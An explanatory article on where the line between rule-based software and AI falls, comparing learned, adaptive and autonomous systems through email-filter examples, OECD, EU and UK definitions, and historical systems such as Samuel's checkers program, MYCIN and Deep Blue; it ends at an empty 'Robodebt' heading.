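# Rule-based software, adaptive AI and claims of autonomy

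## What the terms mean: rules, learning, adaptation and autonomy

Most software follows instructions that programmers wrote in advance. People usually reserve the term artificial intelligence (AI) for systems that learn from data, adapt to what they encounter, or act with some independence from the people who run them. A system may have some of these abilities without the others, and researchers and regulators disagree about which of them, if any, separates AI from ordinary software. The disagreement has practical consequences because "AI" can mean either a handwritten decision table or a system that receives a goal and plans its own steps towards it. A hospital manager might read that "AI" cut waiting times and buy a planning system, when the AI in question was a decision table.

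Documentation does not always show what kind of system is running. Lucca (2026), in *Measure Before You Train*, studied Foyer, a personal email agent in daily use, and learned from its code, not its documentation, that a short list of keywords, rather than a model, assigned a type and an urgency to incoming messages. The word "agent" is also ambiguous. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, point out that researchers apply it to systems that call an outside tool, pursue a goal over many steps, or change their behaviour over time. Darous (2026), in *Agentic AI*, an article for the French data protection authority, finds no universally accepted definition and attributes this partly to marketing.

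### One email filter, built four ways

An email filter takes a message as input and outputs a decision, such as "junk" or "keep". A system's input-output mapping is the function that determines which output it gives for each input. Engineers can build the same filter in at least four ways, which differ in where the mapping comes from.

The oldest way to build a message filter is to write its rules by hand. For example, a programmer might decide that any message with "prize" in the subject line goes to junk. This is a hard-coded rule, an instruction that a person writes before the system runs and that fixes which output follows from which input. A system whose behaviour comes from such rules is a rule-based system. The category includes expert systems, which chain many rules together to reach a conclusion. Foyer's keyword list was also rule-based. It labelled a message "offer", "request" or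 "update" if one of a handful of Italian or English words appeared in the subject or preview, and "other" if none did. It could never output "spam" or "newsletter", because no rule produced those labels.

A regression filter starts from examples. People label a few hundred old messages as spam or not spam, and a fitting procedure then looks for the numbers that best reproduce their labels. In a logistic regression, a standard statistical method, the calculation for each message is

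z = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ, and p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)),

where each x records how often a given word occurs in the message, each w is the weight of that word, b is a constant and p is the estimated probability that the message is spam. Suppose the fitting ends with b = −1, a weight of 2.1 for "winner" and a weight of −1.7 for "meeting". A message that contains only "winner" gets z = 1.1 and p = 0.75, and goes to junk if the threshold is one half. Add the word "meeting" and p falls to 0.35, so the message stays. Nobody wrote those weights. This is learned behaviour: behaviour that comes at least in part from fitting a model to data, and not from rules a person wrote.

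"At least in part" matters because people still shape much of the result. Lucca fitted a regression to about two hundred labelled messages from one inbox, and it identified the right message type 77% of the time, against 57% for always guessing the most common type. A person had chosen the labels and the features. Lucca also decided to treat ignoring a message that needed action as ten times as bad as creating a needless task, and a threshold fitted to that weighting cut the wrongly ignored messages from 12 of 68 to 7. The regression never output "spam" or "offer", because the data held only three examples of spam and five of offers. A missing rule can cause the same gap in rule-based software, but the fix there is to write the rule, while a learned model needs more examples.

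The builder of the language-model filter skips the labelling. A language model is a neural network, a very large formula with adjustable numbers, which its developer has already trained to predict text. The builder writes a prompt describing the categories and gives it to the model with each message. Lucca gave Google's Gemma 4 one-line definitions of each type and no labelled mail from the inbox, and the better of two versions got the type right 74% of the time, which was not a statistically significant difference from the regression. The model's developer and the builder both fixed this filter's behaviour, the developer months earlier by choosing the training data and method, and the builder by wording the prompt.

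The agent filter also uses a language model, but gives it tools and lets it run in a loop. It can search the mailbox, open an earlier thread, check the calendar and send a reply. *EmailBench* (Singh, Uniyal and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft study, tested such agents with 46 tools and a limit of 15 rounds per task. One task was to create a "Projects" folder with three subfolders and sort messages into them. The agent had to create the folders and use the identifiers that the mail system returned in its later calls. The programmers fixed the tools, the prompt and the limit, but the model determined the order of steps during the run. On the same tasks, GPT-5 averaged fewer than two tool calls, while a reasoning version of GPT-5.5 averaged almost nine.

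### Training, use and change

Three of the four filters contain parameters, which are numbers that a fitting procedure sets. The regression's parameters are the weights w and the constant b, and a language model has billions of similar numbers. During training, the procedure adjusts the parameters. During use, also called deployment or inference, the system applies them to new input. A trained model is frozen if its parameters no longer change once it is in use. The regression above is frozen after fitting, and so is the language model, even though its answers are fluent and varied.

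Adaptation after deployment is a change in a system's behaviour during use, caused by what it encounters there. For example, if the regression filter refits itself every night on the messages its owner has rescued from junk, it may send the same newsletter to junk on Monday and to the inbox on Friday. Other kinds of change can resemble adaptation. Lucca ran one version of Gemma 4 twice on the same 231 messages, at the setting meant to remove randomness, and measured accuracies of 74.0% and then 74.9%. The parameters were identical, and the difference came from noise in the hosted service. Foyer's keyword list was also replaced by a model between two rounds of measurement, but a person made that change by rewriting the software.

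A frozen model may answer differently when a builder pastes a few labelled messages into the prompt, because the input has changed while the mapping from input to output has not. (In Lucca's test, adding three examples per type left Gemma 4's accuracy about the same.) An agent can also write notes and read them back on later tasks. *Agentic Software* (Cao, 2026) describes Hermes Agent, an open-source framework that saves procedures after complex tasks and revises them when they fall short. Because its behaviour then depends on past tasks, the system can be called adaptive even if its language model's parameters stay frozen.

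### Workflows and agents

Cao, whose paper argues that agents amount to a new kind of software, describes the loop formally. At step t, the model M takes the current state s and the stored memory m and outputs an action, a = M(s, m). The surrounding software executes the action, which produces the next state, and the cycle repeats. Cao contrasts this with traditional software, in which engineers write all the decision logic before the system receives any input, and describes an agent's decision logic as generated at run time. The contrast is a little too strong, because M does not change from one step to the next. The run generates a sequence of actions, but the function that produces them already exists.

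The loop adds run-time control, meaning that the system chooses its next step while it runs, depending on what it has just found. Any program with an "if" statement has a little of this, but the programmer listed the branches in advance. *Building effective agents*, by Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang of Anthropic, distinguishes workflows from agents by what determines the sequence of steps. In a workflow, code sets the sequence, even if a language model carries out some of the steps, whereas in an agent the model directs the process and its own use of tools. A filter that asks a language model whether a message is a refund request, and then always sends refund requests to one program and technical questions to another, is a workflow. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* similarly excludes simple chatbots and sentiment classifiers because the model in them does not control how the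 work is carried out.

Nobody can therefore tell from the model alone whether a system is an agent. The language-model filter and the agent filter could run on the same frozen parameters. In *Mind the Gap*, Jego (2026) compared eleven regulatory instruments and industry frameworks and concluded that legal definitions regularly confuse a property of the model with a property of the architecture built around it.

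### Three separate questions

Someone who calls a filter "intelligent" or "autonomous" may mean that it learned its behaviour, that its behaviour still changes in use, or that it acts without people. A system can have one of these properties without the others. For example, the owner might let the rule filter and the regression filter move mail to junk unsupervised, use the language model only for suggestions, and allow the agent to send replies.

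| Filter | Learned its behaviour? | Still changes in use? | Acts without people? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rules | No | No | Yes |
| Regression | Yes, from labelled mail | Only if it refits on the owner's corrections | Yes |
| Frozen language model | Yes, in the developer's training | No | No, the owner files each message |
| Agent | Yes, in the developer's training | Only if it keeps notes or other memory | Yes, up to any step that needs approval |

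The rule filter learned nothing but works alone all night, while the language model learned from an enormous body of text but its suggestions take effect only when a person acts on them. The owner could reverse which one acts alone in a minute by changing a setting, so the last column depends mostly on how people deploy a system and only partly on how they built it. In Anthropic's products, for example, a user can let the model read a calendar freely but require approval before it sends an invitation, according to Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026). Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines how people use the company's agents, including how much autonomy people grant them.

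Operational autonomy is the degree to which a system works without human intervention. Some authors instead use "autonomy" to mean epistemic autonomy, the degree to which a system relies on what it has learned rather than on what its designer built in. Lassiter and Bent likewise list learning and autonomy as separate dimensions of what makes a system an agent, alongside interaction with an environment, pursuit of goals and consistency over time.

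Neither kind of autonomy implies competence. In the Microsoft tests, 99.7% of the tool calls by Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, went through without a technical failure, but the agent passed only 33.5% of the tasks. An autonomy claim, a statement that a system rather than its programmers or operators produced a result, therefore needs care. For example, "The assistant answered 400 customers by itself" is a claim about operational autonomy, and it does not establish that the assistant learned anything or that its answers were good.

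### The OECD and EU definitions

The definition with the widest legal reach is in Article 3(1) of the European Union's AI Act. It describes an AI system as a machine-based system that is designed to run with some degree of autonomy and may adapt after deployment. The system has objectives, whether stated or not, and infers from its input what output to produce. That output may be a decision, a prediction, a recommendation or a piece of content, and it can affect things in the physical world or in a virtual one. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) divide this definition into seven elements: the machine basis, autonomy, adaptiveness, objectives, inference, outputs, and influence on an environment. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority. Amendments to the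 Act, which entered into force on 27 July 2026 according to AKOS, the Slovenian communications regulator, did not change the wording of this definition.

Most of that wording comes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body whose members are mainly rich countries. The OECD adopted a definition with its AI principles in May 2019 and revised it in November 2023. The older text described a system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that humans define. The OECD dropped the requirement that humans define the objectives because a language model acquires some of its objectives from imitating text and from human feedback. It added "content", to cover systems that generate text or images, and the phrase about inferring from input. It also added adaptiveness after deployment, as in recommender systems that adjust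 to a user's tastes. One aim of the revision was to align the definition with the EU rules then under negotiation. The EU's legislators also wanted close alignment with international organisations, as stated in *Recital 12* of the Act's preamble.

The two texts differ slightly on change in use. In the OECD version, AI systems vary in their levels of autonomy and adaptiveness. In the EU version, a system "may" exhibit adaptiveness, which the European Commission interprets as making that feature optional. Autonomy is required, but the threshold is low. A system that takes typed input and generates an output that no person exactly specified already has enough. Inference is therefore the main criterion separating AI from other software. Recital 12 excludes systems that rest on rules defined solely by people to execute operations automatically. It counts as AI both machine learning and approaches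 that reason from knowledge encoded by experts, so "inference" is broader than "learning". The Commission gives a spam filter trained on labelled mail as an example of an AI system. This appears to cover the regression filter, although the Commission's remarks on logistic regression elsewhere in the guidelines leave some doubt.

### Positions on where the line falls

Some researchers count a system as AI only if it learned its behaviour from data, which includes the regression filter and excludes the rule filter. Critics reply that expert systems have been part of AI for decades, and that a definition excluding them is really a definition of machine learning. Other researchers classify systems by how they act while running, regardless of where the behaviour came from. By that test, the language-model filter and the agent could fall into different categories even though they have the same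 parameters. Researchers who make adaptiveness the test disagree about frozen models, which change a great deal in training but not in use. On autonomy, some require only that a system run without human intervention, while others say a system that relies wholly on its designer's knowledge is not autonomous, however long it runs unattended. Literature reviewers have to choose one of these positions before they can decide which studies to count.

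## The view that AI is what learns instead of following written rules

Many researchers count a system as AI if at least part of its behaviour is learned. They argue that learning changes what people can know about a system before using it, and therefore how people should test it and who should answer for its mistakes. This argument does not depend on learned systems performing better than those that follow written rules.

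### Why learning might matter

Rules cover the cases their authors thought of, and Foyer's keyword list could only label everything else "other". A regression filter outputs a probability for any mixture of words, including mixtures its builders never considered. The probability may be wrong, but it reflects how past messages with those words turned out.

Supporters also point out that a learned mapping does not appear in the source code. Anyone can predict what the rule filter will do with a message by reading its rules. The regression filter's code contains the formulas for z and p, which are the same whether "winner" has a weight of 2.1 or −2.1, so the filter's behaviour depends on the fitted numbers. Even someone with all of a language model's parameters could not work out its answers by reading them.

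The remaining argument is about how systems fail. When a keyword rule sends a job offer to junk, someone can find the line responsible and the person who wrote it. A learned system can fail because of its examples. A UK government white paper on AI regulation from March 2023 gives the hypothetical case of a credit tool that learns from incomplete or biased data, leading a lender to offer people different terms depending on their race or gender. This can happen without a programmer writing a rule about race, and a review of the code would not reveal it. A tester would have to run the tool on many applicants and compare the outcomes between groups. The people who collected the data and those who decided the tool was ready share responsibility with the programmers.

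### Samuel's checkers program

Samuel (1959), in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, argued an early version of this view. Programmers then had to spell out every method of solution in detail, which was slow and expensive, and Samuel expected learning from experience to remove much of that work. Textbooks often credit Samuel with the phrase "without being explicitly programmed", but Samuel aimed only to reduce explicit programming, and the checkers program still contained a great deal of it.

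It looked a few moves ahead, scored the positions it reached, and worked backwards on the assumption that it would pick the highest score on its own turns and its opponent the lowest. The score was a weighted sum,

score = P + w₁t₁ + w₂t₂ + … + w₁₆t₁₆,

where P is a term for the advantage in pieces, which Samuel fixed, and each t measures some other feature of the position, such as how freely a side can move. Samuel wrote a list of 38 such terms. The program selected 16 of them and set the sign and size of each weight.

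It did this by playing against itself, as Alpha and Beta. Beta kept the same formula for a whole game, while Alpha changed its formula as it played. Alpha saved its score for each position and, a move later, compared it with the score from a new look-ahead. If the later score was higher, the terms that had counted in favour of the earlier position gained weight and the terms that had counted against it lost weight. Terms that repeatedly showed the weakest correlation with these corrections moved to the bottom of a reserve list, and others replaced them. When Alpha won, Beta received Alpha's formula. After Alpha lost three times, the program changed Alpha's formula drastically, in case it had got stuck.

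In a first series of 28 games, Alpha won 16 and lost 12, and amateurs found it tricky but beatable. Samuel then made the learning more stable, and in the next 28 games Alpha won 18, lost 4 and drew 6. The two series are not strictly comparable, partly because a programming error stopped Beta from updating during part of the second. Samuel nevertheless concluded that a computer could learn, in eight to ten hours of play, to beat the person who had programmed it. In a later paper, *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II*, Samuel reported a much better learning method, but the program still could not outplay masters.

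Samuel's checkers program gives some support to all three arguments for the learning criterion. Samuel tried to define some concepts that expert players use and could not, so nobody could have written them as rules. The code listed 38 terms but did not show which 16 were in use or with what weights. In the first series, at least 20 different terms held the largest weight at some point, two of them returning with the opposite sign. The program also had weaknesses that Samuel had not written into it. Bad play by an opponent often misled the early version, and after 28 games it still could not win with two kings against one in a double corner.

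### Breiman's two cultures

Samuel wrote the form of the scoring formula and left the weights to the program. Statisticians had long worked in a similar way, and Breiman (2001) criticised them for it in the paper *Statistical Modeling*, which described two cultures. In the data modelling culture, which Breiman roughly estimated to include 98% of statisticians, the analyst assumes that a formula with random noise, such as a linear or logistic regression, generated the data, then estimates the parameters and checks how well the formula fits. In the algorithmic modelling culture, the analyst treats the process behind the data as unknown and looks for any function that predicts well, such as a decision tree or a neural network.

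Breiman's distinction between two modelling cultures depends on whether a person chooses the form of the mapping in advance. It does not separate written rules from learned behaviour, because both cultures fit models to data. The regression filter belongs to the first culture, in which a person chooses the form. The distinction allows a stricter criterion for learning, under which fitting a few numbers into a ready-made formula does not count.

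Breiman also offered a way to test systems that nobody can check by reading. The analyst sets some cases aside, fits the model to the rest, and compares its predictions for the cases set aside with what happened. In one consulting project, Breiman used 25,000 chemical compounds to build a decision tree that detects chlorine from a compound's mass spectrum, a record of the weights of its fragments. On 5,000 other compounds, the tree was right 95% of the time, both for those with chlorine and for those without. In another project, a regression that forecast Los Angeles ozone levels from more than 450 weather variables failed on the two years of data held back for testing because it raised too many false alarms.

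Breiman's experiments also strengthen the argument about source code. Removing a random 2 to 3% of the training data could produce a quite different decision tree with almost the same error. Fitting a small neural network to the same data 100 times, from different random starting weights, produced 32 distinct solutions of about equal accuracy. The fitting program was the same every time, so no one could tell from reading it which solution would result.

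### The UK definition: adaptivity and autonomy

The UK government's white paper used similar reasoning to define AI. The government found no general definition with wide support, so it chose the two characteristics, adaptivity and autonomy, that it thought made special regulation necessary. Adaptivity means that developers train a system, "once or continually", and that it works by inferring patterns that people often cannot easily see. Training may also enable the system to make kinds of inference that its programmers did not envisage, so its results can be hard to explain. Autonomy means that some AI systems can make decisions without a person's express intent or ongoing control, which can make it hard to assign responsibility.

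"Adaptivity" in the UK definition is close to learned behaviour, whereas "adaptiveness" in the EU's AI Act refers to possible change after deployment. A model that is trained once and then frozen can therefore meet the UK definition. The government's example of a text-to-image generator counts as adaptive because it learned from online content, whether or not it changes afterwards. Harasgama, Pearce and colleagues (2026) adopted the UK definition in their review, *Artificial Intelligence Tools for Automating Evidence Synthesis*, but took it to mean that AI can learn continually.

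A comment in the Law Gazette, a magazine for solicitors, treated adaptivity and autonomy as inevitable results of how machine-learning systems work. That is plausible for adaptivity but less so for autonomy, since the rule filter also works unattended. The definition excludes the rule filter only because it requires both characteristics. The regression filter is harder to classify. Developers train it, but its weights are easy to read, and the government cared about adaptivity because people often cannot see what a system has learned.

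The government did not try to settle such cases. It planned for existing regulators to regulate uses of AI rather than the technology itself, and argued that a rigid legal definition would soon go out of date. Each regulator could interpret the two terms for its own field, and the government would watch for inconsistencies.

Regulators and researchers can use the 2023 definition, but it still has no legal force, and the government that wrote it left office in 2024. In September 2026, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), called the existing law patchy and asked for a dedicated AI Bill and a new regulator. The committee described AI systems as machines that, broadly speaking, "perceive, learn and act", and gave email spam filters as an everyday example. In October, the AI minister, Narayan (2026), warned Parliament in a statement,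 *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, about agents that can act on their own and may go beyond their instructions, which is a concern about autonomy more than learning. The same month, Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, reported for openDemocracy that the government was struggling to agree on how far rules should go and which risks they should address.

### Five levels of learning

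Samuel's program and the neural networks that Breiman described both learned from data, but data determined much more of the result in the networks. In *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?* (2026), Poretschkin and Tabea Naeven build on Breiman's distinction and sort systems into five levels by how data shape the input-output mapping. They aimed to clarify the EU criterion of inference, which does not specify how much of the mapping has to come from data.

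At Level 0, the fixed mapping, people specify everything in advance. The hand-written email filter and a program that only calculates averages are both at this level.

At Level 1, people choose the form of the mapping and data determine its parameters. Suppose a filter may use only the hour x at which a message arrives. In a sample of eight old messages, the junk arrived at hours 1, 2, 3 and 23 and the wanted mail at 9, 14, 17 and 19. The builder scores junk as 1 and wanted mail as 0, and chooses a quadratic,

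h(x) = ax² + bx + c.

Least squares, which minimizes the sum of the squared errors, gives roughly a = 0.0095, b = −0.243 and c = 1.43. With a threshold of one half, the filter sends mail to junk before about 04:40 and after about 20:55. Different messages would give different coefficients, but the curve would always be a quadratic.

At Level 2, the program also uses data to choose among alternatives that people have listed. For example, the builder might list forty candidate features. The procedure would start with none, repeatedly add whichever one improves the predictions most, and stop when adding another would improve them too little. Samuel's program is at this level because it chose 16 terms from a list of 38 but could not invent new ones. Samuel knew of no satisfactory way to make it do so.

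At Level 3, the procedure constructs the form of the mapping itself. A decision tree, which sorts cases by a series of yes-or-no questions, is the standard example. One common way to build a tree uses entropy, a measure of how mixed a group is:

H = −Σ p log₂ p,

where p is the share of each class in the group. The eight messages are half junk and half wanted, so H = 1. Splitting them at 06:00 puts three messages on one side, all junk, with H = 0, and five on the other, one of them junk, with H = 0.72. The average, weighted by group size, is 0.45, so the split reduces entropy by 0.55. A split at 11:30 would reduce it by only 0.19. The procedure tries the possible splits, keeps the best one, which here is 06:00, and repeats the process within each group that is still mixed. Its next split is at 21:00, after which no group is mixed. The finished tree sends mail to junk before 06:00 and after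 21:00 and keeps everything else.

On this sample the tree and the quadratic classify mail almost identically. They would differ if a daily burst of junk started to arrive at 12:30. A quadratic can cross the threshold only twice, so it cannot mark both the night and the lunch hour as junk and still keep the morning and afternoon mail. The tree procedure adds two more splits. The builder can limit the size of the tree, but within that limit the procedure determines how many splits there are and where they fall.

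Level 3 also includes methods that never produce explicit rules. For example, a nearest-neighbour filter stores old messages and gives each new one the most common label among the stored messages most similar to it. At Level 4, data also shape the features. People chose the hour of arrival as the input for the quadratic and the tree, whereas a deep neural network, such as a language model, learns its own internal representation of the input.

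Poretschkin acknowledges that the boundary between selection and construction is not sharp. A tree that can split a scale from 0 to 100 only at whole numbers has 99 possible split points. There are 4,851 ways to place two splits, which a person could list, but about 15.6 trillion ways to place ten, so calling that a choice from a list means little. By the same reasoning, Samuel's program is near the upper end of Level 2, because there are about 22 billion ways to choose 16 terms out of 38.

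Poretschkin places Level 0 of the scale outside the EU definition of AI and Levels 3 and 4 inside it, but leaves Levels 1 and 2 open, partly because the European Commission's guidance on regression is confusing. The scale covers only systems that developers build from data, so it does not settle whether expert systems are AI.

### When learning produces plain rules

The tree in the example amounts to a single rule, "send mail to junk before 06:00 or after 21:00." A programmer could have written that rule in a minute, and the program would treat every message the same way as the learned one. Critics conclude that learning cannot be what separates AI from ordinary software. Breiman gave decision trees an A+ for interpretability. He described showing one to Colorado judges to explain delays in criminal trials. One branch separated out a slow district, and a judge remarked that people there had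 been dragging their feet.

Supporters reply that the two programs still need different checks. A programmer who types 06:00 presumably has a reason for it, while the learned split is at 06:00 because that is halfway between a junk message at 03:00 and a wanted one at 09:00. A slightly different sample would move the split, and Breiman's trees changed a good deal when a small part of their data was missing. Readable models also tend to be less accurate. A single tree misread 17.1% of handwritten digits in one test, while a forest of trees that vote on each answer misread 6.2%, but Breiman gave forests an F for interpretability.

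The reply holds for testing, but not for the argument that nobody can read a learned mapping, because a small learned tree is readable. A yes-or-no line must therefore depend on either a program's origin or its readability. If it depends on origin, two programs that behave identically can fall on opposite sides, and an inspector needs the development records to tell them apart. Drawing the line by readability puts the small tree on the same side as the hand-written rules and the forest on the other, but then the criterion is no longer learning.

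### How much people decide in a learned system

The other common objection is that people shape learned systems too. Breiman's chlorine tree depended on 1,500 yes-or-no questions about mass spectra, which drew on research into how chlorine shows up in them. Samuel wrote the 38 terms, decided that two kings were worth three ordinary pieces, and fixed the sign of the piece-advantage term. If he had reversed that sign, learning would have made the program better at losing its pieces. People also choose the data and the loss function, the measure of error that fitting is meant to reduce, as with Lucca's tenfold penalty for wrongly ignored messages.

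Supporters accept this but say that such choices limit the mapping without determining it. Samuel could not have typed in the right weights, because he did not know them or even the signs of most terms. Critics can add that data also influence hand-written rules, since a programmer may read two hundred old messages before writing a keyword list. The supporters' best answer is that the programmer still decides on each rule, whereas in the regression a fitting procedure produces the final mapping from the examples.

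That answer preserves a yes-or-no line, but if any fitted part is enough, a long hand-written program with a single fitted threshold counts as AI. A stricter line needs a cut-off somewhere on Poretschkin's scale. The reasons for the learning criterion do not determine where it should go, because they apply weakly to a regression with three weights and strongly to a language model. A system can also move down the scale during development. Poretschkin holds that merging two similar intervals from a learned tree leaves its level unchanged, but that if experts replace the learned split points with their own, that part of the system loses the ability to infer.

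The objection also narrows the claim about accountability. Learning makes it harder to trace a bad output to a particular line of code, but people are still responsible for the system because they chose its features, examples and goal. If Samuel had reversed the sign of the piece-advantage term, the mistake would have been his, even though nobody wrote the program's individual moves.

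## The case against excluding rule-based systems

A definition of AI that requires learning leaves out much of what AI researchers built between the 1950s and the 1980s. Some critics object on historical grounds, because written rules, logic and search were the field's main programme for decades. Others are less concerned with what the word means than with regulation. They point out that an automated decision can cost someone money whether or not the system learned anything, so they want any regulation to cover rule-based systems. A person can accept either argument and reject the other.

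### Symbols and search

In 1956 the Logic Theorist, a program by Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw, proved theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, Whitehead and Russell's attempt to derive mathematics from logic. It eventually proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in the book's second chapter. Nobody trained it on examples. It worked backwards from each theorem through the rules of logic, using rules of thumb to pick which line of reasoning to try first.

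Newell and Simon later turned this way of working into a general claim in their Turing Award lecture, published in 1976. They described a physical symbol system as a machine that holds patterns, called symbols, combines them into expressions, and runs processes that create, copy, change and delete those expressions. An expression can stand for an object, such as a chess piece, or for a procedure that the machine can carry out. Their physical symbol system hypothesis holds that being such a system is necessary and sufficient for general intelligence. This means that anything with general intelligence, including a person, will turn out on analysis to be a symbol system, and that a large enough symbol system can show general intelligence if someone organises it properly. Newell and Simon added that these systems solve problems by search, generating and modifying expressions until one passes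 the test for a solution.

The hypothesis does not specify where the expressions come from. If it is right, a system that people wrote entirely by hand could be intelligent, and learning would be just one way for a system to acquire its expressions.

The evidence since 1976 weighs against the claim that symbols are enough in practice. Hand-written systems stayed narrow, and the strongest current systems are neural networks trained on data. That counts against symbolic AI as a route to general intelligence, but a field includes its less successful research programmes too. Search also remained in use. AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, combined a search through possible moves with trained networks.

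The older meaning of AI, which includes rule-based systems, also survives in official definitions. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) reviewed academic papers and more than 80 regulatory and technical documents, and traced most regulatory definitions to a few sources, chiefly a textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig and a 2019 OECD paper. The OECD paper allows a model to be based on "data and/or expert knowledge". Some reviews of hospital software, such as *Real-World Barriers to and Facilitators of Implementing AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Bogner, Thomas and colleagues, 2026), also count rule-based tools as AI.

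### How MYCIN chained rules

MYCIN, a Stanford program of the 1970s, advised doctors on serious bacterial infections. Its knowledge consisted of several hundred rules that its developers wrote with medical specialists. A separate part of the program, the inference engine, chose which rules to apply. To identify a bacterium, the engine looked for rules whose conclusions named one. It then checked each rule's conditions by applying further rules in the same way or by asking the doctor.

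Each conclusion carried a certainty factor, a number from −1 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). When a rule had several conditions, the engine took the lowest certainty among them and multiplied it by the rule's own factor. If two rules supported the same conclusion with positive factors x and y, the engine combined them as

x + y(1 − x).

Two of MYCIN's rules, slightly simplified here, concerned Bacteroides, a group of gut bacteria. One gave a factor of 0.6 if the organism was gram-negative (a result of a standard staining test), rod-shaped and able to grow only without oxygen. The other gave 0.7 if the infection had started in the blood, the sample came from a normally sterile part of the body, and the bacteria had probably entered through the gut. Suppose the laboratory is certain about the stain and the shape. Suppose also that an earlier rule has set "grows only without oxygen"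 to 0.8, because the sample grew in the oxygen-free bottle and not in the other. The first of the two rules then gives

min(1, 1, 0.8) × 0.6 = 0.48.

If the conditions of the other rule are all certain, it gives 0.7, and the combined certainty that the organism is Bacteroides is

0.48 + 0.7 × (1 − 0.48) ≈ 0.84.

That result could then meet a condition in the treatment rules. A doctor who wanted to know the reason for a question could type "WHY", and MYCIN would display the rule it was working on.

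Victor Yu and colleagues published a blind test of MYCIN in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* in 1979. They collected treatment recommendations for ten difficult meningitis cases from MYCIN, five infectious disease specialists on the Stanford faculty, two less senior doctors and a medical student, and added the treatment each patient had received. Eight outside specialists rated all the recommendations without knowing that one set came from a computer. They rated MYCIN's choices acceptable 65% of the time, compared with 42.5% to 62.5% for the five faculty members and 30% for the student.

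The test was small, and MYCIN beat the best faculty member by two ratings out of eighty. Hospitals never adopted the program for routine care. Still, it matched specialists on a task that takes years of medical training, and it produced the recommendations for the ten patients itself by applying rules that people had written. Excluding MYCIN from AI means defining AI without regard to the difficulty of the task or the quality of the answers.

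### Deep Blue's unwritten moves

IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ to 2½ in May 1997. It searched and scored positions in the same basic way as Samuel's checkers program, but its engineers set most of the weights by hand, with advice from grandmasters.

A rule-based chess program can choose a move that nobody wrote into its code. Suppose it can capture a pawn or retreat a knight. After the capture, the opponent has two replies, which lead to positions that score +3 and −2. After the retreat, the two replies lead to +1 and 0. The program assumes that the opponent will pick the reply with the lower score, so the capture scores −2, the retreat scores 0, and the program retreats the knight. If the search went one move deeper, the scores might favour the capture.

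Deep Blue scored between 100 and 200 million chess positions a second, using circuits that recognised about 8,000 patterns on the board. The team had prepared its opening moves, and the machine looked up some endgames in tables. In all other positions, its engineers could read every weight but still had to run the machine to find out what it would play.

One argument for the learning criterion is that a person can predict a rule-based system by reading its rules. This is true of a keyword list but not of a program like Deep Blue, which searched through billions of positions. Its builders had to judge it much as Breiman judged his decision trees, by watching its results on cases they had not prepared. The argument about blame is stronger, because if Deep Blue undervalued an exposed king, the cause was a pattern or a weight that someone on the team had chosen.

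### The AI effect

Supporters of the historical argument suspect that people stop calling a technique "AI" once they understand it. John McCarthy, who helped name the field in 1955, complained that "as soon as it works, no one calls it AI any more". *Defining the scope of AI regulations* (Schuett, 2019) discusses this remark as the "AI effect". *Defining AI in Policy versus Practice* (Krafft, Young and colleagues, 2019) cites Donald Michie, who in 1971 treated "AI" as a label for whatever computers could not yet do properly.

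Researchers at the Stanford Research Institute published the search method A* in 1968, while working on the robot Shakey. Programmers now use it to find routes through maps and video games, and few of them would call it AI. On this view, a definition that requires learning also relabels the field's older successes as ordinary software, and today's spam filters could later be relabelled too.

The complaint that people stop calling software AI once it becomes familiar explains how they use the word, but it does not show that they use it wrongly. Perhaps chess search turned out to be just a clever algorithm, in which case dropping the label corrected a mistake. The shift also happens in casual usage, and Schuett points out that a specific written definition does not change just because the public has got used to a technology. "Learned from data" will still apply to spam filters when everyone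 finds them boring, so the complaint applies to the learning criterion only if its supporters chose it because rules no longer impress them.

### What researchers and policy documents mean by AI

Krafft and colleagues compared how AI researchers and policy documents use the term "AI". In the first of two surveys, in 2019, 98 researchers rated on a seven-point scale whether each of six technologies was based on AI. Agreement was 93% for Siri (Apple's voice assistant), 80% for automated licence-plate readers, 74% for software that compares police booking photos, 60% for the Roomba robot vacuum cleaner, 11% for an infrared camera and zero for binoculars. Government employees in an earlier study had not thought of licence-plate readers or the photo software as AI, so the label depends a good deal on who is using it.

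To compare definitions, the team used the scheme in Russell and Norvig's textbook, which classifies them by whether they concern thinking or behaviour, and whether the standard is human performance or an ideal, such as reasoning correctly or achieving a set goal. Eighteen of the 98 researchers wrote their own definition, and 72% of those definitions used an ideal standard. Because this sample was small, the team asked 86 researchers directly in a second survey. About two-thirds preferred an ideal standard, both when they chose between sample definitions (65%) and when they chose the most important characteristic of AI (66%). To check the results, the team repeated both surveys with researchers recruited through social media and personal contacts, 108 in one and 44 in the other.

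The policy analysis covered 40 English-language documents from 2017 to 2019 with "artificial intelligence" in the title. Fifteen made recommendations about AI without defining it. Of the definitions in the others, 57% compared machines with people. The word "human" appeared in 62% of the policy definitions, compared with 28% of the researchers' definitions.

Neither standard requires learning. A program that behaves like a person because of hard-wired rules meets a human-behaviour definition, as Krafft and colleagues note, and a program that achieves its goal meets an ideal one. But the survey supports including rule-based systems only indirectly. None of the six technologies was an expert system or a decision table, and some researchers may have picked Google's definition, one of the samples with an ideal standard, because it described programming that "learns and adapts". The answers also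 predate ChatGPT, which has probably changed what people think of first when they hear "AI".

Krafft and colleagues concluded that definitions comparing machines with people best fit hypothetical future systems, so policymakers who rely on them may overlook software already in use. They recommended the OECD's 2019 definition, which did not yet mention inference and on a plain reading could cover a fixed formula.

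### Robodebt

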